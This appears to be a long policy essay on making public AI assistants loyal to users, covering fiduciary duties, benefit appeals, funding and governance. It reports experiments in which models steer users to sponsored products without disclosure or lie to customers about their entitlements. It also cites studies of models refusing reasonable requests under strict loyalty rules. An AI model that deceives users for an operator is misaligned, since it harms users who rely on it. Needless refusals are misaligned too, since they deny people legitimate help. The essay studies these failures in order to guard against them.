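The applicant needed loyalty, which means acting for the user's interests, as the user would see them, when they conflict with those of the operator, the supplier or the funder. A correct answer about when the passport office opens is no evidence of loyalty, because everybody wants the user to have it. Better evidence comes from questions where a full answer would cost the operator money or embarrass a minister.

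The phrase "as the user would see them" stops an operator from deciding that whatever suits the operator is good for the user, but it doesn't oblige the assistant to do whatever a user types. For example, a man who asks how to cash in his whole pension would presumably want to hear about the tax bill first.

A loyal service can still be neutral between insurers or parties, and it doesn't have to recommend anything. A Pension Wise guider is being loyal, without giving regulated advice, when they explain the drawbacks that a client's pension company would rather not dwell on.

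### Lawyers, trustees and "information fiduciaries"

The legal model for loyalty is the fiduciary, a person or organisation that the law requires to act with loyalty and care towards someone who relies on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives two justifications for these duties. The first is that clients are vulnerable, because they hand over money, secrets or power to experts whose work they can't easily judge. The second is economic, because no client could write a contract covering every choice a lawyer might make. The law therefore adds a general duty to make the choices the client would have asked for, and courts can review the lawyer's conduct afterwards.

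Over time, the broad duties have produced narrower rules for each profession:

| | Loyalty | Care | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee | Incur only reasonable costs | Invest prudently and keep the trust's property separate | Keep records and account to the beneficiaries |
| Lawyer | Have no conflicts of interest | Protect the client's confidences | Keep the client informed |

A trustee with several beneficiaries also owes them impartiality. The trustee may give their interests different weights, but not out of favouritism or self-interest.

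Jack Balkin, an American law professor, proposed extending this model to technology companies. His *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015) describes an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of their relationship with another person. According to the abstract reproduced in *Fiduciaries* (2020), he argues that people depend on digital businesses that use their data to predict and control their behavior, so companies such as Facebook and Google should owe users care, confidentiality and loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do.

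Khan and Pozen (2019) disagreed in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. According to the passage quoted in LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, they argued that the proposal would cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and only by undercutting directors' duties to shareholders, undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both. They also feared it would make people complacent about the platforms' power and lead them to give up on stronger regulation.

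Directors must already obey laws that reduce profits, so the point about shareholders is not decisive. The business model is a bigger difficulty. If a company earns its money by selling advertisers access to its users, a duty of loyalty would either forbid much of its business or be too lax to change much. A public service has no shareholders and need not sell advertising, so these objections mostly do not apply to it. The worry about complacency remains, since a government could call its assistant loyal and hope that nobody asks who wrote its instructions.

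### Proposals for loyal AI

Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, applied the idea to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes any remaining conflicts transparent and puts users' interests first. They say designers should remove clear conflicts, such as recommendations that earn money for the system's creators or funders. Designers should also publish the system's goals so that users or auditors can check them, and preferably let users adjust trade-offs such as price against privacy.

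Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone is enough, because companies tend to bury notices in terms of use that nobody reads, or show so many that people click them away. They add that an assistant presumably has no salary or pride to protect, so it could be more loyal than a human professional. That is true of the software, but the people who build and run it have interests.

Benthall and Shekman therefore attach the duties to the operator and propose a sequence for designing a system that upholds them. The designers first settle the system's purpose and its principals, the people it must serve. They then work out those people's best interests and how to combine them if they differ, and only afterwards design for loyalty and care. A benefits department following this order would have to decide at the start whether its assistant serves the claimant or the department.

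If the department doesn't decide, the claimant may come last by default. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a sample specification for training a model, in which the developer's instructions generally take precedence over operators' instructions, and operators' over users'. Users keep certain protections that operators cannot override, so much depends on what those protections are.

Recent work has focused on agents that shop or negotiate for people. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that loyalty goes beyond helpfulness, and gives the example of Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission. Such a service can help a customer find a dress and still have a reason to recommend the more expensive one. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) warns that a company's secret instructions to an agent could breach the duty of loyalty, and proposes that agents be loyal to the user except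 where this would break the law.

Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the American organisation Consumer Reports are building prototypes of such agents, according to the lab's *Loyal Agents*. Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026), a report for the same initiative, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None included a duty of loyalty, and all left users with most of the risk of relying on the answers. Greenwood suggests that companies building on these models should promise specific duties by contract, such as disclosing any seller's payment that influences a recommendation. A government could make the same promise in law.

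### A claimant asks whether to appeal

Suppose a reassessment cuts a woman's disability benefit from £600 to £400 a month, and she asks a government assistant whether it is worth appealing. Suppose also that she has a month to appeal to an independent tribunal, which could restore the full rate from the date of the cut or reduce her award further.

If the award runs for two years, £4,800 is at stake, and any money she wins comes out of the department's budget. Officials may want her to get the right amount, but the assistant they run could still favour the state at several points.

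| Layer | How it could tilt | What a loyal operator would do |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Include the department's account of how it makes decisions, but not the tribunal's pages or success rates | Add the tribunal's pages, the law and guides by independent advisers |
| Instructions | Tell the model to encourage users to settle matters with the office first | Tell the model to state the right to appeal and the deadline whenever someone mentions a cut |
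| Refusals | Treat "is it worth it?" as a request for advice and decline | Decline to predict her result, but give the general facts and a route to a human adviser |
| Tone | Open with the long wait and the risk of losing more | Put the possible gain and the risk side by side, with figures |
| Logging | Store the conversation where officials handling her case can read it | Keep it away from them and delete it promptly |

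Most of these tilts have an innocent explanation, which makes a deliberate tilt hard to prove. GOV.UK Chat declines requests for advice because a wrong recommendation could do real harm, and many disputes end faster if people ring the office first.

A discouraging tone could also save the department a lot of money, even if every sentence in the answers were true. Suppose 4,000 of the claimants who asked would otherwise appeal, and 40% of them would win £4,800 each, or £7.68 million in all. If the tone put off one in ten, 160 fewer people would win and the department would save £768,000.

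The questions an assistant asks also matter. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how a shopping agent could steer people through its questions as well as its answers. In public guidance, an assistant that never asked for the date on a person's letter could fully explain the appeal process without warning them that they had only two days left to appeal.

Logging may be the least visible risk to the claimant. If she types that she can walk to the shops on a good day, the department could use that sentence against her at the tribunal. The law may not protect her. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), which Greenwood describes, a federal court held that lawyer–client privilege did not cover material that a criminal defendant had produced on his own initiative with the consumer version of Claude while preparing his defence. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does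 Your AI Work For?* that conversational agents should meet a fiduciary standard, partly because people confide in them about subjects like mental health and money.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) offers a useful checklist for a loyal answer. It lists five kinds of information a service agent can disclose: corrections of the user's mistakes, the options, the rules that limit them, the consequences of each choice, and relevant facts the user did not ask for.

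A loyal assistant would first ask this claimant for the date on her letter, because a missed deadline could rule out an appeal. It would then tell her how to appeal, what evidence might help (perhaps a doctor's account of her bad days) and how often similar appeals succeed. It would explain that she could win £4,800 but also risks a lower award. It would also tell her that the department that cut her benefit runs the assistant, and name a free adviser outside the department who can read her letter.

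The assistant shouldn't promise her a win or urge her to appeal. If she mentioned savings above the legal limit, it should tell her her case looks weak. A service that encouraged every appeal would be disloyal in a different way, because hopeless cases put claimants through months of worry.

### A supplier with something to sell

Suppose a public body runs an assistant for people choosing an annuity, and the company that supplies the model also sells advertising to insurers. The public body takes no commissions and publishes its documents and instructions, so nothing under its control appears to create a conflict of interest.

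The supplier could still tilt the answers through training, for example if the model learned to describe the supplier's advertisers more warmly. If the assistant used the supplier's search tool, that tool could favour them too. The supplier might also want the conversations, since a list of people about to spend their pension savings would be valuable to an insurer. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility that a company's owners, or political parties that pay it, could influence a model's political answers in the same way.

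A loyal operator's contract would forbid the supplier to keep or use the conversations. Ordinary software could rank the annuities by the income each would pay, much as the Wahl-O-Mat computes its scores, so that the model only explained the results. Testers could also swap the insurers' names while leaving the figures unchanged. If the model then described an offer more or less warmly, the brand would be influencing the description.

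### Do models favour the sponsor?

Experiments in 2026 found that many models favour whoever deploys them, though the best ones now resist some kinds of pressure.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour airlines that paid the site a commission. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

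In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and when they did, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem.

When told to put the customer first, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often in nearly every case, sometimes over 90% of the time. A government that wrote "always act in the user's interests" into its assistant's instructions without testing the effect could therefore make things worse.

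Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments on 12 models and found a simple defence, which is for the user to ask for a neutral comparison table first. This cut the rate at which models recommended the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and from 53.0% to zero for two older OpenAI models. A public operator could build such a table into every answer about products.

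The table would be less useful to someone who needed to avoid a product altogether. Maier and colleagues also told the models to promote payday lenders and then had a user describe money troubles. The two OpenAI models mentioned the lenders or their loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes the test closest to the benefit appeal, a benchmark called KnownLieBench. It puts 18 models in the role of customer-service agents in eight fields, including airline refunds, health-insurance claims and debt collection. In the relevant cases, a written rule entitles the customer to something the company would rather not give. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to check that it knows what the customer is owed, so that they don't mistake ignorance for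 lying. The model then talks to a simulated customer, either with a private business incentive to refuse or with an explicit order to deny the entitlement and invent a reason.

On average, the models lied in about a quarter of conversations when they had only the incentive, and in about 69% when they were ordered to lie. The table gives results for some of the models when the customer started out distrustful.

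| Model | Lied with only an incentive | Lied when ordered to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |

An operator can therefore choose a model that will refuse to lie for it, which would also protect claimants if a later minister wanted the assistant to lie. But the main score counts only false statements, so a model that scores 0% could still fail to mention a claimant's right to appeal.

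Among the 11 models that lied most, lies worked 58% of the time on customers with high trust and 18% of the time on those with low trust. The customer was another AI model, so these figures don't measure how people behave. If people behave similarly, a government assistant's lies would be more likely to succeed, because many users would already trust it.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 keen readers to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were secretly marked as sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and only 22% of that group noticed any bias. Warning people beforehand and labelling the books "Sponsored" reduced the share only to 55.5%,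 a difference that could be chance.

The sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and people who chose with the persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. The experiment therefore measured influence more than harm. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* describes a report arguing that policymakers should make sure either that AI agents work for users or that users understand when they work for a company. On this evidence, the second option, which relies on disclosure, would still give users little protection.

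An assistant can also pick up a bias from the material it reads. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in an online shop that put its preferred products in slots labeled "sponsored". On its low reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product every time without these slots, but only 63.3% of the time with them. Moving a worse product into a sponsored slot raised its sales from 0 to 48 out of 60. A benefits assistant might similarly give too much weight to whatever comes first in its documents.

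Strict loyalty rules can make an assistant refuse reasonable requests from the person it works for. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models acting for one person while talking to another, for example selling a car without revealing the lowest price the owner would take. Nine models failed in fewer than a fifth of cases. Three failed in more than half, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from the person they worked for, such as summarising her own notes. Li and Shi also wrote seven loyalty rules into the instructions and tried further training, but changes that reduced leaks tended to increase refusals. In Greenwood's tests, an older, smaller model also sometimes declined tasks that the user had authorised. A benefits assistant with strict rules might refuse to discuss appeals to avoid saying anything disloyal.

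### Duties to taxpayers and other people

A benefits department has to protect public money, and an assistant that helped everyone contest everything would cost taxpayers a lot and overload the tribunals. Criminal courts face a sharper version of this conflict. In many countries, the state pays both the prosecutor and the lawyer of a defendant who can't afford one. The defence lawyer must not lie to the court or waste its time, but nobody expects her to save the state money by arguing less well.

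The same division of labour works for benefits. The officials who decide the claim and the legislators who write the rules already represent the taxpayer, and a claimant who wins an appeal gets only what the law already entitled her to. Loyalty to claimants also includes telling them when their case is weak, which should keep some hopeless appeals out of the tribunals.

Conflicts between citizens are harder to handle. A lawyer can't normally act for both parents in a custody dispute, but a national assistant will inevitably talk to both. It can explain the law fully to each without depriving the other of anything they were entitled to. It shouldn't reveal one parent's conversation to the other, and I would be wary of letting it negotiate for either, because the same operator would then be running both sides.

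Aguirre and colleagues consider an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which an assistant delays the secretary-general's plane because its user has double-booked dinner. They reply that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's own concern for other people, with firm ethical limits for users who have no such concern.

### When the user's wishes are bad for the user

An assistant that does whatever people ask can hurt them, as when a saver wants to put his whole pension into something that sounds like a scam. Here too the assistant could follow the example of a good lawyer, who tells a client bluntly that an appeal will probably fail and then lets the client decide whether to go ahead. For requests that seem morally wrong, Aguirre and colleagues similarly suggest that the assistant ask the user to reflect and then wait for instructions.

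Trustees have more freedom to overrule people, because the law defines prudent investment for them and they control the money. A guidance service has no such control, so it has less reason to substitute its own judgement. A claimant who drops a good appeal because she can't face another year of paperwork has made a sensible choice, even if it looks like a mistake in purely financial terms. Someone in immediate danger is an exception, and the assistant should pass that conversation to a human.

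Protecting users from themselves is also a convenient excuse for an operator. A department could say it discourages appeals because they are stressful, and it might even be sincere. An assistant that withholds something for the user's own good should therefore tell the user so and explain where else to ask.

### Can a state be loyal against itself?

Ombudsmen are a partial precedent. They investigate citizens' complaints about public bodies, usually at public expense, which shows that governments can pay for findings they don't like. But an ombudsman is impartial and supports the complainant only if the complaint is justified. A publicly funded defence lawyer is a better match because she takes the citizen's side from the start.

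A defence lawyer's loyalty depends on protections that an assistant lacks. She follows professional rules, could lose her licence for betraying a client, and doesn't let the prosecutor edit her advice to the client. An operator can rewrite an assistant's instructions in an afternoon, and America.gov's answer about grocery prices changed about as fast, whatever the reason.

The objection is therefore largely right about an assistant that a department runs to explain its own decisions. It is much weaker against an assistant run by a separate body, if someone outside the government of the day can enforce that body's duties.

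### Duties in order of priority

Each duty should describe something a tester can observe. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) does this for negotiating agents by turning five duties from agency law, including loyalty, confidentiality and candour, into events that either appear in a log or don't. A tester could similarly give a benefits assistant the details of a cut and check whether the reply includes the deadline.

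If two duties in the list below conflict, the earlier one takes precedence. The first four belong in a statute, because operators and suppliers have the most to gain from breaking them. The rest could go into the assistant's published instructions, with regular tests for both needless refusals and disloyal answers.

1. Don't lie to anyone or help anyone break the law. This comes before loyalty, as it does for a lawyer in court.
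2. Don't steer users towards an outcome because it benefits the operator, the supplier or the funder. The statute should ban both payments and instructions that have this purpose.
3. Keep conversations away from anyone who decides the user's case or wants to sell the user something.
4. Tell users about their options, rights and deadlines even if they don't ask, including how to challenge the operator's own decisions.
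5. Ask for any fact that would change the answer, such as the date on a letter, before giving the answer.
6. When declining a question, tell the user so and name an independent person or organisation that can help.
7. Explain the risks of a choice once and clearly, and then leave the decision to the user.
8. Tell users who runs the assistant, who pays for it and who supplied the model. This comes last because Salvi and colleagues found that labels did little to protect people.

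## Who should pay for a public-interest assistant?

It is easy to make an assistant tell users who pays for it, but harder to decide who should pay, because any funder can threaten to withdraw the money, and the people running the service know that. Existing services have tried several ways of funding themselves.

| Way to pay | Who can threaten the money | How quickly | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
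| Yearly grant | The legislature, or the ministry that hands it out | Within a year, sometimes within a day | SHIP and the US navigators |
| Levy on firms | The firms, by lobbying ministers and regulators | Usually over several years | Britain's Money Advice Service and its successor |
| Fixed-term contract | Whoever awards the next contract | When the term ends | Germany's UPD until 2023 |
| Endowed foundation | Bad investments, or a change in the law | Slowly | None, since Germany's new foundation lives on yearly payments from insurers |
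| User fee | Users who stop paying | At once | None, though a MedPAC member has suggested one for SHIP |
| Free or discounted supply | The AI company | When the offer ends | Malta's free year of ChatGPT Plus |

Of these, a yearly grant is the most vulnerable to cuts, which can come almost without warning, as they did for the American navigators in 2017. But it also makes elected representatives decide every year whether the service is still worth having. That is an advantage for something as new as an AI assistant, because some assistants will deserve to lose their funding.

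Levies have been steadier. The Money and Pensions Service raised £176.5 million from them in 2024/25, and its *MaPS Corporate Plan 2026/27* gives a budget of £220 million, about 25% more, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same work. SHIP's appropriations took ten years to rise by 6%. Financial firms pay £196.3 million of the British budget and pension schemes pay £23.7 million. About half of the budget, £109.1 million, goes to debt advice, which levy payers praised while attacking the Money Advice Service. The levy doesn't make the service independent of ministers either, since the money comes through the Department for Work and Pensions.

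A fixed-term contract protects a service from sudden cuts, but towards the end of the term good staff start looking for other jobs, as they did at the UPD. An AI assistant has fewer staff to lose, but a new contractor would need things like its instructions, test questions and record of past mistakes, and the old contractor may keep them unless the contract forbids it.

An endowment would be the hardest source of funding to threaten and the most expensive to set up. A foundation that spent 3% of its capital a year would need €500 million to replace the €15 million that German insurers pay the patient advice foundation. Replacing SHIP's $55.2 million would take about $1.8 billion. Few finance ministries would commit that much to a service whose running costs nobody can predict five years ahead. An endowed assistant would also be hard to close if it turned out to be bad.

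User fees make a service's funding depend most directly on its users, but they keep out the people who most need free help. Robert Cherry, a doctor on MedPAC, suggested in April 2026 that SHIP might charge a nominal fee for an appointment within five business days and keep appointments free for people willing to wait 30 days. His suggestion appears in Awesome Capital's *Brokers Get Paid More to Enroll Seniors in Medicare Advantage* (2026), a blog's copy of a MedPage Today report. With a 30-day wait, anyone who called in the last month of Medicare's 54-day autumn enrolment period would have to pay or miss the deadline.

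### What an assistant costs to run

AI suppliers usually charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes, so the bill grows with every question. GOV.UK Chat uses a language model several times per question. The operator also has to pay for evaluation, in which specialists mark the assistant's answers to test questions, and for human handover, when the assistant passes someone to a member of staff.

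No government seems to have published a full breakdown of the costs, but a rough estimate shows which part matters. The table assumes 50,000 questions a day, all year, the most that the British government hopes its assistant could take over from call centres. The unit costs are guesses, and the 5p is probably high.

| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 5p per question | £0.9 million |
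| Evaluation | 2,000 test questions a month, each marked by two specialists who take ten minutes at £40 an hour | £0.3 million |
| Human handover | One question in ten, 15 minutes at £30 an hour | £13.7 million |

On these assumptions, handover costs 15 times as much as the model. Halving the price of the model would cut the total by about 3%, while halving the staff would cut it by nearly half, so an official looking for savings would look at the staff first. Many of these staff would already work in the call centres, so not all of the £13.7 million would be new money. But if the department has promised the Treasury savings from the assistant, the savings have to come from those jobs.

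Medicare already refers people to a service that lacks the staff to help them all. According to MedPAC, the national helpline refers people with complicated cases to SHIP, whose sessions last more than three times as long as an average helpline call. When a SHIP office is full, it tells the helpline to stop sending people and directs the public back to the helpline. If an assistant referred hard cases to SHIP without any money for SHIP to handle them, more people would be sent back and forth in this way. The assistant would still appear fully available, because it would keep answering easy questions. One SHIP office told MedPAC that it was exploring simple rule-based chatbots for routine questions, which would at least free some of its counsellors' time.

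Paying for people and software together may be better value than paying for either alone. *Right Plans or Wrong Incentives?* (2026), an issue brief from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, describes how the economist Jonathan Gruber and colleagues studied agents on a large private Medicare exchange. In 2015 the agents' customers lost an average of $1,260 through poor choices of plan. By 2017 the agents had an AI tool for comparing plans, and the average loss was $278 lower. The study compared two periods, so other changes may explain some of the difference, and customers were still losing nearly $1,000. Even so, a gain of $278 per customer would be far more than the few pence it costs to answer a question with AI.

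### Renting a model or running an open one

An operator that rents a commercial model pays little when few people use the service, which suits services with sharp peaks in demand, like Medicare counselling in the autumn. It can also change supplier, as the Government Digital Service did when it moved GOV.UK Chat to Claude. But the supplier sets the price and can withdraw a model, and the operator then has to repeat its tests on the replacement.

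The alternative is for the operator to download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model on its own computers. The operator can keep one version for as long as it likes, and no outside company has to see the conversations. The computers and engineers cost money even when few people use the service, so this makes more sense for several departments sharing one system than for a small service on its own.

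Most open-weight models still come from companies, but Switzerland has a public one called Apertus, which ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They documented the training data and methods as well as publishing the weights, so outsiders have some chance of finding a bias that came from training. With most models, outsiders can only test the answers. But a Swiss canton that used Apertus to answer questions about housing benefit would still have to pay for documents, instructions, testers and staff for the hard cases, which make up most of the cost.

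An open model also doesn't necessarily serve the user better. In the flight-booking tests, open-weight models favoured the sponsor nearly as often as older commercial ones. In the customer-service test, some commercial models refused to lie even when ordered to, and an operator that cared mainly about loyalty to the user could reasonably rent one of them.

It would be sensible to rent a model and keep an open one in reserve, testing the open one on the same questions every month. On the figures above, that would add about £0.3 million a year for marking, plus some computing costs. The reserve model would only have to be good enough for the operator to refuse a price rise or worse terms.

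### Malta's free year of ChatGPT

Malta has gone furthest in giving citizens an assistant supplied by an AI company. The Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026), a press release of 16 May, announced a free online course on using AI, open to citizens and residents aged 14 and over. The course takes about two hours, and anyone who finishes it gets a year's subscription to either ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot. OpenAI (2026) called the partnership a world first and said that the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA), a public body, would manage distribution.

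MDIA's *AI for All (AI għal Kulħadd)* sets out the licence terms. The subscription is free for 12 months from activation. It is personal and revocable, and the holder may not sell it or give it away. MDIA has "no obligation to renew, extend, or fund subsequent periods". The first subscriptions will presumably start to run out around May 2027. Users can then pay, go back to the free version, or stop, unless the government buys another year, which it does not appear to have announced.

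Take-up was quick at first. *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (The Malta Independent, 2026) reports that more than 29,000 people registered and started in the first seven weeks. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that by early November about 50,000 had applied and about 32,000 had finished the course. It also reports that the government refuses to publish its agreement with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information. When Darren Carabott, an opposition member of parliament, asked for a copy, economy minister Silvio Schembri offered to let him read it in confidence and gave no figure for its value.

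It is therefore impossible to say how much of the first year Malta paid for and how much OpenAI gave away. The price of a second year is easier to estimate. Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* puts ChatGPT Plus at $240 a year and points out that neither Schembri nor George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, had addressed what happens after the first year. (As British chancellor, Osborne announced the end of the Money Advice Service in his 2016 Budget.) If all 32,000 had chosen ChatGPT and the government renewed at the list price, the bill would be about $7.7 million. That is small compared with the €100 million that Malta's last budget set aside for digital technology. But the government would be negotiating with a company that knew tens of thousands of voters had got used to its product.

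The terms would matter less if Malta had bought its own assistant, but it seems to have bought access to a general one. The press release describes a course and a subscription, but no instructions or documents chosen by Malta to guide the answers. If so, in the report's terms, OpenAI is both supplier and operator, and the state is only a funder. A Maltese pensioner who asks ChatGPT about her pension gets the same product as a paying customer anywhere, under consumer terms that Greenwood found include no duty of loyalty. If she returns to the free version next year, she may also see advertisements, since OpenAI has been testing them.

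The scheme looks like a reasonable way to teach people about AI. The University of Malta developed the course, and anyone with an electronic identity can take it. Other governments are copying the subscription part. In July Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, promoted free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). Estonia was more careful about its supplier and opened talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic when it planned AI for its schools. Any government that accepts such an offer could at least publish the contract and fix the second year's price before the first year begins.

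### The case for a public option

Some people think governments should offer a "public option" for AI. The term comes from American debates about health insurance, where it means a government plan that competes with private ones. In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), the security technologist Bruce Schneier argues for federally funded models that would exist alongside commercial ones and set a baseline of price, quality and ethics for companies to match. He thinks AI controlled by billionaires and corporations will reflect their interests. Public models would also give citizens a say in decisions that companies now make alone, such as whether to train on copyrighted work and who gets access when there isn't enough computing power for everyone.

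In *Policy 101*, a primer from Harvard's Ash Center, Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir add that public investment would make government less dependent on firms whose interests may conflict with its own. They want computing, data and models to be publicly owned and democratically overseen, and the government to hire enough technical staff to build and evaluate AI itself. The precedents they cite include ARPANET, the American defence network that led to the internet.

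The hiring proposal is the strongest part for a guidance service. Whoever owns the model, an operator must be able to judge it to know whether the supplier is serving users well. ARPANET is a weaker precedent. Public research started the internet, but private companies ended up running most of it, which is the outcome a public option is supposed to prevent.

The argument about access has also weakened since 2024. Anyone with a phone can already use a good chatbot free. But they can't easily get one that has no advertisers, keeps their questions away from people who might misuse them, and tells them how to appeal. A government can provide that with a rented model, because most of the protection comes from the instructions, the documents and the contract.

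A larger objection is that politicians could interfere. Schneier wants "a transparent and accountable agency" to run public AI. The CDC is accountable to an elected government, and a member of that government had the agency's page on vaccines and autism rewritten. A minister who controlled how a national model was trained could affect every service built on it at once, and the change would be much harder to spot than a rewritten web page. Open training data would help, but only if someone with the time and skill went through it.

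Private ownership doesn't remove this risk, since the US government already uses its purchasing rules to press companies about their models' politics. But a department that rents a model can switch to a supplier that has resisted the pressure, perhaps one in another country, which a department required to use the national model can't do. For guidance, that seems a good reason to spend public money first on the assistant and the people behind it, and to make a public model pass the same tests as any other. Schneier's case for public models may still hold for research, or for languages that companies neglect.

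### Would people choose it?

Researchers designed an experiment for early 2026 to measure how much users value a government label on an AI assistant. They planned to recruit about 5,000 American adults and split them randomly into two roughly equal groups. Participants who had used AI assistants, or were interested in them, would each make ten choices. In one group, every choice would be between two private assistants, branded ChatGPT or Gemini, and "None of these options". In the other group, every choice would include three assistants, at least one of them from the government.

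Four features varied from one choice to the next:

| Feature | Private assistants | Government assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Name | OpenAI ChatGPT or Google Gemini | "Provided by U.S. Digital Service", or "Sponsored by U.S. Digital Service, Powered by Google and OpenAI" |
| Performance, out of 100 | 60, 70, 80 or 90 | The same |
| Access | Limited or unlimited | The same |
| Price per month | $0, $10, $20 or $30 | $0, $5, $10 or $15 |

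A respondent might choose between ChatGPT at 90 points for $20, Gemini at 80 points with usage limits for free, and the government's assistant at 80 points without limits for $5. From thousands of such choices, the researchers can estimate how many dollars or points of performance people would give up to have or avoid a government provider. Comparing the two groups would show whether a public option attracts people who would otherwise choose no assistant or mostly takes customers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The researchers use two government labels to test whether people mind a private model behind a public name, the arrangement GOV.UK Chat uses.

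The researchers do not appear to have published any results, and even good results would leave gaps. The choices are hypothetical, so respondents don't spend any money. The government's assistant never costs more than $15, so the two kinds of provider share only two prices, $0 and $10. None of the four features covers confidentiality or whose side the assistant is on, so respondents have to infer these from the provider's label, and their opinions of the present government will also affect their choices. People who have no interest in AI skip the choices altogether, and they probably include many of those whom guidance services fail to reach.

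### A dollar for every dollar

Medicare offers the best figures for estimating what a levy could raise. At MedPAC's April 2026 meeting, the commissioner Gokhan Metan compared the $6.9 billion that agents and brokers receive with SHIP's $55.2 million, a ratio of 125 to 1. He suggested that for every dollar Medicare Advantage plans pay agents, another dollar should go into a pool for SHIP. He also suggested that Congress could make a one-off payment to make up for past years, then raise SHIP's funding in line with Medicare membership.

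Metan thought $6.9 billion was too low, and he may be right. The Joint Economic Committee projects that Medicare Advantage insurers spent $13.3 billion on brokers in 2025, including fees as well as commissions. That figure extends a trend from earlier years, so it is also uncertain.

| | MedPAC staff total | Joint Economic Committee projection |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to agents and brokers | $6.9 billion | $13.3 billion |
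| Raised by a dollar for each dollar | $6.9 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Compared with SHIP's $55.2 million | 125 times | 241 times |
| Raised by one cent for each dollar | $69 million | $133 million |

A full match would raise far more than SHIP could spend. It has about 10,000 counsellors, many of them unpaid, and it couldn't hire and train a hundred times as many. A match of one cent on the dollar would more than double its current funding, which would be roughly enough to restore its 2008 level of funding per Medicare member.

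Fully matching what insurers spend on brokers would also be expensive for patients. The Joint Economic Committee found that insurers spent an average of $234 per member on brokers in 2023, about a third of what they reported spending on extra benefits such as dental care. If insurers paid for a matching levy by cutting those benefits, members could lose about a third of them. A levy of one cent per dollar spent on brokers would cost $2.34 per member.

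Even a small levy on commissions has two design faults. Insurers would owe less whenever they paid agents less, as some already do by stopping commission on certain plans. Agents send more clients to SHIP when that happens, so SHIP's income would fall just as its work increased. The levy would also depend on records that insurers would rather not keep. According to MedPAC, insurers report only the minimum and maximum rates they pay independent agents, and most Medicare Advantage plans report a minimum of zero and the highest maximum allowed. Total spending on brokers appears in separate financial filings, but a change in federal rules exempted insurers from reporting it for 2018 to 2022. If the government relaxed the rules again, nobody could calculate the levy.

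A charge per member would avoid both faults, because Medicare already has an exact count of each plan's members. Medicare Advantage has about 35 million members, so an annual charge of $2 each would raise about $70 million, and the total would grow with the programme. Congress could set the rate in law and require that a fixed share of the money pay for counsellors, so that it could not all go to an assistant. Insurers would still lobby against the charge, but they would need a vote in Congress to cut it.

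Insurers shouldn't pay for everything. An assistant for Medicare would also serve people who chose original Medicare over Medicare Advantage, and ordinary taxation is the fairer way to pay for them. SHIP already receives some state and local money, so adding a grant to an insurer levy would not be unusual. The service would then lose all its funding only if insurers and Congress both turned against it.

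## Who should govern the assistant, and how can outsiders check it?

A minister can control what an assistant tells people without changing its budget, by choosing who runs it or by having someone edit its instructions. The rules on appointing, dismissing and instructing the people who run it therefore matter as much as its funding.

### Five ways to run an assistant

| Form | Who appoints the board | Who can dismiss the board | Who can change the instructions |
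|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's own digital team (GOV.UK Chat) | No separate board; civil servants run it under a minister | The department can move or replace its staff | The team, or a minister through the team |
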